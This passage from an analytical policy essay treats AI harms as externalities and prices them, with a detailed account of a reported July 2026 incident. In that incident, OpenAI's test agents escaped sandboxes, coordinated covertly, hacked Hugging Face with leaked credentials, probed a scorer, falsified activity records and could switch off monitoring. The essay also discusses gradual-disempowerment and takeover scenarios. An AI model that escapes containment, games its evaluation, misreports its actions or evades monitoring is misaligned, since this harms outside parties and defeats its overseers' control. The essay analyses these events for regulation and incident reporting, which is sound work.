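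Shapira and Zingales distinguish chemicals that persist, such as PFOA, from chemicals that break down and so do only temporary damage. Many AI harms probably resemble the second kind, since a developer can withdraw a bad model in an afternoon, and for those it is reasonable to release first and correct later. But a developer can't recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded, or give a child back ten years of schooling, so the case for testing before release is stronger there.

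## Harm spread over many people or caused by many companies

A company can pay almost nothing for harm spread over many people, even when the harm appears at once and the company could easily pay for it. Suppose a shopping agent built on a developer's model makes a mistake that costs 10 million people $40 each. A single victim who had lost the full $400 million would sue, but nobody will spend $500 to bring a $40 claim.

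Harm can also be diffuse because many companies each contribute a little and nobody can prove that any one of them caused it. Pooling the victims' claims, which helps when losses are small, doesn't solve this problem because the victims still don't know whom to sue.

### Ten million losses of $40

A class action lets a few victims sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so one set of legal bills covers all the claims. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law usually sets a minimum of $750 per work, so the authors did not have to prove what they had lost. The law sets no such minimum for most of the harms people fear from AI.

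The amount a company pays can differ greatly from the amount its victims receive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, reported in 2019 that a weighted average of about 4% of people who received notice of a class settlement filed a claim. If the shopping agent's developer had to pay $40 only to people who filled in a form, 400,000 claims would cost it $16 million, a cost share of 0.04. If it had to put the whole $400 million into a fund, its cost share would be 1, even if the same few people claimed. The second settlement deters far better, regardless of who gets the unclaimed money.

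Many cases never get that far. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free, and in 2011 the Supreme Court let the company enforce a contract that barred class actions. OpenAI's terms contain a similar clause for American users who don't opt out, though it cannot bind non-users whom the product harms. TransUnion, a credit agency, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. In 2021 the Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false label. Exposure to a risk or a general loss of trust probably wouldn't be enough to claim damages either.

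Regulators can add up small losses without finding the victims first. Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 for collecting people's facial data without consent. But a regulator has to choose its cases, and it may lack the power to remedy the harm. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned an award of about $1.3 billion that the FTC had won for borrowers, because the law the FTC had used allowed injunctions but not repayment.

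Governments can also sue over a public nuisance, meaning harm to a right that the whole community shares, such as public health. Californian cities and counties sued three companies on this ground for promoting lead paint for homes. A judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion, an appeal reduced the sum to about $409 million, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. The money was for making houses safe, and children the paint had already poisoned would have needed their own claims. Other states' courts are less willing to apply public nuisance law to lawful products. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

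A company can overlook diffuse harm because of how it counts. Suppose a developer's risk committee reviews only decisions that could do more than $5 million of harm, and its product teams make 300 choices in a year that each do $2 million. Together those choices do $600 million of harm, and the committee reviews none of them. This problem is separate from how little the company pays for the harm. Merging its lists of organisational and societal risks would not correct it, because the committee would still have to add up similar entries.

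### Twenty companies and one harm

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose 20 companies' chatbots each add one unit of false medical advice to the internet, and readers stop trusting any online medical advice once the total passes ten. If any one company had added nothing, the total would still have been 19, so each can truthfully say it made no difference. Making each company pay damages in proportion to its market share, as California did for the drug DES, solves this problem only if the products are almost identical.

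Climate litigation shows how far courts might extend the idea. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over a glacial lake that threatened the city of Huaraz. Researchers had traced about 0.5% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE, so he asked it to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, about €17,000. A German court dismissed the case in 2025 because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe its share. Shares of emissions are easy to calculate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but there is no comparable unit for an AI developer's contribution to public distrust.

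Even a correctly calculated share of the harm can be too small a charge when harm grows faster than the activity causing it. Suppose ten companies each produce one unit of a harmful activity, and the harm in millions of dollars is the square of the total number of units. Ten units do $100 million of harm, so each company's equal share is $10 million. But if one company stopped, the harm would fall to $81 million, so its unit adds $19 million. A company that earns $12 million from the activity would pay its $10 million share and carry on, although everyone together would be better off if it stopped. To prevent this, the charge has to reflect the harm each company adds.

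In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety, they write, when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". They add that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the application's builder, the business that deploys it and the user, so it is unclear whether existing liability law is adequate. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. The passage does not estimate the size of these effects.

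### What researchers have measured

Overreliance on AI is the diffuse harm with the best evidence, though that evidence comes mostly from short experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a higher opinion of AI. A separate survey of 666 people linked heavy use of AI tools to lower critical thinking scores, but the participants rated themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The study of Polish colonoscopy clinics comes closest to measuring a loss of skill.

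Even a small percentage of users can be many people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused the attachment, and Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on psychological effects early and mixed.

Researchers studying degraded information have measured effects in single conversations and pieces of writing. Models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. People who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards those it suggested. Whether such effects add up to a less informed society has so far been studied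 only in theory. In a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them the answer, that contribution disappears, and shared knowledge can collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this result depends on how far people cut their own effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. Acemoglu's model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, which looks weak now that AI systems contribute to research.

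Concentration within the AI industry is easy to measure. American organisations produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese ones 24.2%, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues' report. Showing that this concentration has taken power from anyone else is much harder. AI could move income from workers to the owners of companies, but studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on total employment. Other studies find that employers want fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues say the idea that individual effects could cross some threshold and disrupt society remains "highly speculative".

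### Cognitive debt

The most detailed attempt to price this kind of harm comes from Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theoretical paper. People run up cognitive debt when they use AI to produce work that they could not reproduce, check or correct themselves. Meng divides the total debt by people's unaided ability and calls the result leverage, as if skill were the capital that backs a loan. Their reliance on AI imposes three costs on others:

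- **Systemic risk.** People who use the same AI systems make the same mistakes at the same time. Each user's reliance makes a general failure a little more likely, and the user bears little of the loss.
- **Loss of a public good.** Skilled people catch errors on behalf of everyone else. Someone who lets a skill lapse takes account of their own loss but not of the errors that others will now miss.
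- **An arms race.** When some workers produce more with AI, employers expect more from all of them, so others have to lean on AI too.

In the model, as long as nothing goes wrong, people lower their estimate of the risk and rely on AI more, while the true risk rises. Meng's ideal tax on AI use equals the sum of the three costs, so it should be highest when everything seems to be going well. After a crisis, competitive pressure may lead people to patch AI's failures with more AI.

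This pattern depends on people judging risk only by how often crises have happened, and Meng concedes that someone who understood the whole system need not make this mistake. The rising and falling lines in the paper are simulations, not data. The model also assumes that AI multiplies the user's own ability, so a person with no skill gets nothing from it. This assumption fits a drafting tool better than an agent that does the whole job. AI users would pay the tax, so it would affect developers only through lower sales.

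### Whether small harms can become a catastrophe

Companies and researchers tend to treat catastrophe as a separate subject from everyday harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that this division hides how everyday harms can lead to catastrophe. On the usual "decisive" view, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. On the paper's "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gases do harm in a similar way, building up from emissions that each matter little.

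Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. The problems worsen one another. When governments increase surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. The scenario shows how a collapse might happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A developer has the same difficulty here as with the committee and its $5 million cut-off, because each harm looks too small to belong on the list of catastrophic risks.

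In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that might not involve a collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, workers spend their wages on what they want, and governments need the taxes. If AI does the work, that dependence weakens. Companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence politics and culture. People might remain comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or in the worst case be unable to afford land, energy and food. Each step could be an ordinary business decision. Replacing a worker is not in itself an externality, as Pigou showed in his reasoning about new machines, and no single replacement would change the outcome.

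Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People organise, as textile workers did when they smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ, so Jedlička doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. But the loom-breakers' example also counts against the objection, because their revolt was short-lived and the looms stayed.

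Another critic, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people will own the companies that AI makes rich and can tax AI's earnings, so power is likelier to end up in the hands of a few. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power, even though developers have made AI do what people want, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues its own aims. Gradual problems also give people time to notice and respond.

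However, income from capital is only as secure as the state that protects it, and people with no wage to fall back on have more to lose if that protection fails. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process could begin before AI replaces anyone, because teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, even if what the teams produce reflects human values less well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as existential only if people have lost their influence and, permanently, any realistic means of regaining it, so dependence on AI alone is not enough.

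The argument therefore depends on whether people can still push back by the time they want to. If they can, strikes, boycotts and new laws will eventually make companies bear some of the cost. A company that waits for pressure before acting will have the least reason to act in the worst case, when people can no longer push back and it bears none of the cost.

### Banks before 2008

Banks have already been through a crisis in which each one measured its own risk, but the danger came from what they all did together. The standard measure was value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $100 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in a hundred. From the late 1990s, regulators let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to decide how much capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, they needed for trading.

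Banks calculate value at risk as if their own trades did not affect market prices. But many banks held similar mortgage securities and paid for them with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. When prices fell in 2007, the banks' measured risk rose, so they sold securities to reduce it. The sales pushed prices down further and raised the measured risk at other banks. That August, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Economists including Jon Danielsson had warned regulators in 2001 that value at risk ignored the effect of banks' own behaviour on markets.

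In July 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, cited estimates that subprime mortgages would cause credit losses of $50 billion to $100 billion. The US Government Accountability Office later concluded that the financial crisis might have cost the American economy more than $10 trillion in lost output. Much of that loss fell on people who had never bought a mortgage security.

Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed a better measure in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, which they published in final form in 2017. A bank's systemic expected shortfall is the amount by which it can expect to fall short of the capital it needs, given that the banking system as a whole is short. Two invented banks show the difference:

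| $ billion | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital now | 10 | 10 |
| Capital it needs | 8 | 8 |
| Loss in its own worst year in 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss in a year when the whole system is in trouble | 6 | 1 |
| Capital left in that year | 4 | 9 |
| Shortfall in that year | 4 | 0 |

Both banks would report the same value at risk. But healthy rivals can lend to Bank B or buy it if it has a bad year, while Bank A runs short in a crisis, when nobody can help. Suppose a crisis comes one year in 20 and each dollar of shortfall costs the rest of the economy $3. Bank A, which would be $4 billion short in a crisis, should then pay 0.05 × $4 billion × 3, or $600 million a year, and Bank B should pay nothing. Acharya and colleagues proposed a tax along these lines, with an extra charge for losses that a government guarantee would cover.

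Among American financial firms, those that had borrowed more before the financial crisis, and whose shares had fallen most on the stock market's worst days in that period, lost the most in 2007 and 2008. Measures of each firm's risk considered in isolation predicted very little of these losses.

Regulators chose a simpler tool. Since the crisis, international rules have required the largest banks to hold extra capital, mostly 1% to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. Regulators set this surcharge by scoring each bank on its size, its links with other financial firms, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. The Federal Reserve reasons that a bank whose failure would do four times as much harm should be a quarter as likely to fail. Banks respond to the surcharge. In 2015, for example, JPMorgan Chase shed well over $100 billion of deposits, partly to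 lower its American surcharge.

The score measures how much harm a bank's failure would do, with little regard to whether other banks would fail at the same time. Ten medium-sized banks that made the same bad bet could all escape the surcharge. Systemic expected shortfall would identify them, but only if their share prices had already moved together.

Better measurement alone probably wouldn't have prevented the crisis, because banks also had an incentive to keep lending. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said of lending for company buyouts that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He expected the boom to end but saw no way for one bank to stop while the others continued. Poor measurement did separate damage, since banks' risk measures left out even losses that fell on the banks themselves, including those that ruined Lehman Brothers.

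### An AI version of the surcharge

If many organisations rely on the same AI model, they could all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI agent with a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have one on average, and the chance of more than 30 is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on one model and share its faults, there could instead be a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once, leaving no nearby hospital to take their patients. Each hospital would record the same 1% risk in its risk register in both cases.

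Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, express this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They show that adding agents does not dilute the risk from a shared model. Using several models helps, but agents that defer to one another more under stress can still fail together. Their numbers are illustrative, and they consider estimating real ones the main unsolved problem.

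To set an AI surcharge, regulators would first have to measure how far models fail together, which is possible in part. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests tracking what developers share, such as training data, cloud providers and evaluation tools. Regulators would also look for warning signs, such as one method of getting round safeguards working on models from two or more developers within a short period.

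They would also need to know how much depends on each model. Mehta proposes multiplying the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. Both scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems at the time, so if every developer doubled the autonomy of its models, the autonomy scores would stay the same. A measure meant to detect danger building up across an industry needs a fixed scale.

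The EU's AI Act already uses the term "systemic risk", but applies it to individual models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that a general-purpose model qualifies mainly by matching the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The bank surcharge similarly targets the largest firms. Twenty less capable models with the same flaw might escape the Act's extra duties.

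It is also unclear what a developer would have to set aside. Bank capital works because banks' losses are financial, so money can cover them. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no equivalent for an AI agent, since its worst actions can't be undone, even with money. They conclude that only prevention works for these actions, such as denying agents the ability to take certain actions, but they assume that no reviewer can intervene in time. Mehta would require developers of riskier systems to do more testing, restrict the tools their models can use and release more slowly, but admits that AI has no equivalent of investors who reprice a bank every day or a central bank that can lend in a panic.

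Slow harms such as loss of skill would need a different kind of measurement, because no sudden failure reveals them. A regulator would have to know how well people work without AI, and few professions record that. Meng suggests that professionals take exams without AI to keep their skills up. If examiners set comparable exams every few years, the results would also show whether a profession was losing its skills, without requiring data from developers.

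## Internal tests and deployments that harm outsiders

A company can avoid much of the loss from a harm it causes, even when the harm appears at once and everyone soon knows who caused it and who suffered it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The danger arose inside the developer and the loss fell on others, a combination in the earlier table that two-list schemes tend to miss.

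### The July 2026 break-in

Developers test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, because the filters would have hidden how capable the models were. It relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers without direct internet access) to contain the agents, and it intended each agent to work alone.

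Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. From 8 July, agents found ways round the restrictions, left messages for one another in an internal software service and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's own servers.

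OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

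According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at four other online services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and search a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial AI models for that search, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead, but the filters had already slowed its response. OpenAI had switched off this kind of filter for its own agents.

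Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. It had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but it discovered its own role partly through its own monitoring, which flagged odd activity in its systems on 19 July. Staff traced the activity, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

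The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI, and OpenAI's report says that attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The report records no alarm during the two and a half days its agents spent inside another company's servers. OpenAI would probably have discovered their role without Hugging Face's announcement, because the stored credentials pointed to Hugging Face. But it might then have been the only company that knew, and it would largely have been free to decide whether to tell anyone.

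OpenAI did suffer from the incident. It locked away the research model behind most of the attack, delayed some of its largest training runs and drew the attention of state prosecutors. Hugging Face had the clearest claim to compensation, but OpenAI is its customer. In OpenAI's first statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration. Other losses were each too small for anyone to pursue. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. If 200,000 users each spent 15 minutes on this, and their time was worth $40 an hour, they lost $2 million in total and $10 each.

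### Whether California required a report

California's Senate Bill (SB) 53, the first state law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

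The public broadcaster KQED reported in July that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

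| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI reported neither stolen weights nor injuries. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No. The law does list cyberattacks without human oversight among the causes, but no known loss came near this size. |
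| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguably yes. |

KQED's account fits the first three kinds but leaves out the fourth, which does not require injury or damage. The exception for evaluations is also narrower than KQED suggests. It covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that defeats the developer's controls. It would more plausibly cover an Anthropic test from April, also described by KQED, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model to escape its sandbox. ExploitGym, by contrast, has agents attack an assigned piece of software, and OpenAI describes what happened as unintended.

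It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Those facts became public only in August, after KQED's article. But the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer, and rarely to deceive people. A court would have to decide whether deceiving a company's scoring software counts as deceiving the company. It would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's calling the episode a "warning shot" for the world suggests that it did, though the company could reply that the danger lay in weak safeguards that it has since strengthened.

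OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. A spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but reports under SB 53 are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that omits names.

The developer makes the first judgment about whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, so a company that wants to stay quiet has room to do so. For the other three kinds of incident, the duty to report depends on how much harm resulted. If the loss of control had injured one Hugging Face engineer, it would clearly have been reportable, although OpenAI's safeguards would have been just as weak.

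### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws rather than SB 53, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, and neither requires the state to show that anyone died.

The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure tests and close monitoring, and that it broke its own internal policies. The complaint describes other incidents, including attacks on a foreign government's databases of health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it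 allegedly refused to give details of every case. The cases could therefore range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the July attack.

The complaint argues that people and organisations who rely on the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is close to a textbook account of an externality. Those costs would include Hugging Face's repairs, the users' new access tokens, and the precautions of companies that no agent has attacked yet. No individual could easily sue over those precautions, but public nuisance law lets the state act for everyone, as it did over lead paint.

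The deception claim is an imperfect incentive for safe testing because it depends partly on what OpenAI promised. A developer that said nothing about the safety of its tests would be harder to sue for deception, even if its sandboxes were worse. The nuisance claim does not depend on such promises, but OpenAI could argue that it ended any nuisance by shutting down the model and rebuilding its defences. The state would answer that OpenAI is still developing and testing more capable models.

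California wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each responsible defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

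The penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what Wijk and colleagues estimate they used in free computing credits to investigate the incident. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had received a misleading promise, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Repayment may do little for Hugging Face, because California courts usually limit it under the unfair competition law to money that the defendant took from the victim, and OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent on repairs. Profits from an internal test would also be hard to identify, because the test earns no revenue. The order to change practices could matter most, since it would set the level of precaution directly, whatever OpenAI's share of the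 harm.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions. If other labs do have the same problem, that supports a rule covering all of them, but it does not reduce the harm to Hugging Face. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so by early December no court had tested the allegations.

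Other states are also relying on consumer law. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand that it stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Pennsylvania's announcement says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which it never did. Consumer law deals mainly with what companies sell and what they tell buyers, but this model wasn't for sale and the main victim hadn't bought it.

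### Models that only the developer uses

Most of the July attack came from a research model intended for a small number of OpenAI's staff. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Customers who would leave a developer over a dangerous product cannot do so if they have never heard of it.

Internal models can also have weaker protection than public ones. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. A filter that blocked hacking would have ruined the test, but OpenAI could have used a monitor to warn staff when an agent left the test environment. It already had much of the technology, so adding this precaution would probably have taken less work than inventing one. The company has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions during research.

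A company can also easily misplace a hacking test on its risk register, listing it as a safety measure and not as a danger because its purpose is to reduce risk. The test protects people from the released model, but it endangers anyone the model can reach while the test runs. If courts or regulators made testing expensive, developers might test less and release models they understood poorly. Any charge or penalty should therefore depend on how well a company contains its tests, not on how many it runs.

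The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had also escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Developers now give such models more and more of their own work, including, as Anthropic has disclosed, AI research. Developers get the gains in speed, but anyone connected to the internet bears some of the risk.

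SB 53 covers internal use better than many laws do. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, but these summaries are confidential. The law requires a public safety report for a new model only when a company makes the model available to others, so a model used only internally doesn't need one.

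Model theft can also harm outsiders, although the earlier table put it on the company's side because a rival could sell a cheap imitation. Thieves could remove the safeguards and use the model for fraud or cyberattacks. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, and by then it would be too late to get the copies back.

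As in the precaution model used earlier, a company that counts only its own lost sales may spend far too little on preventing a theft, or nothing at all. A company with more sales to lose would spend more, and an AI model that earns billions probably gets much of the security it needs for commercial reasons. A research prototype that nobody will ever buy has little commercial value to protect, apart from any trade secrets it contains, even if it is more dangerous than anything on sale.

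### Reporting near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines about the near miss. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The disaster led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty for it, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. Airlines are also legally required to tell American accident investigators immediately about certain serious incidents, including some near collisions on runways, even if nobody is hurt. Under the international definition,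 an incident is serious if there was a high probability of an accident, regardless of how much harm resulted.

By that standard, OpenAI had several things to report before the attack of July 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI's agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission. In a separate experiment, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. | An internal team noticed the messages between agents and some of the internet access. |
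| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network for ways in. | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July. |

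The attack that reached Hugging Face began the day after testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Their response suited a loss to the company, such as an outage or a security breach. It restored the service but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways out. The division of risks might explain this, since an outage is an organisational risk and an escaped agent does not fit easily into either category. Poor communication between teams would also explain it. OpenAI's account supports the communication explanation more directly, though separate risk lists with separate owners would make such a failure more likely.

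On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the internal software about the flaw its agents had exploited. The security industry has long expected companies to report such flaws privately so that the maker can fix them. OpenAI's report mentions no similar warning to outsiders about the agents that had found the flaw, and no comparable custom existed for giving one.

A developer has little financial reason to tell others about its near misses. Suppose that five developers use the same software, and that a flaw in it gives each a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. One of them discovers the flaw through a near miss and fixes its own copy. Telling the other four would remove $40 million of expected harm, but the first developer would get none of that benefit. If the admission would cost it $5 million in bad publicity and legal fees, it will stay silent. Recording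 organisational and societal risks in a single register would not change this incentive, but a legal duty to report might.

Existing laws only partly cover these harms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cyberattack is therefore reportable even if nobody is hurt, and the July break-in would probably qualify. But the AI Act, which underlies the Code, largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Code applied to the research model that did most of the damage. The Code's reporting rules also apply mainly to harm that has already happened.

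New York's legislature came closer to the aviation approach. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required a report within 72 hours of several kinds of event, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft of its weights or a critical failure of controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. The July failure at OpenAI would have had a good chance of qualifying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The signed version keeps the 72-hour deadline but does not take effect until January 2027.

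Near-miss reporting rules have drawbacks. Agents cheat on tests constantly, mostly in trivial ways, and an office that received every case would learn little from them. A developer that reported 80 losses of control might also look worse than one that had not noticed its own. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so poor monitoring delays the duty to report or removes it. Aviation has less of this problem because radar, flight recorders and other pilots often provide evidence of a close call whether or not the crew admits it.

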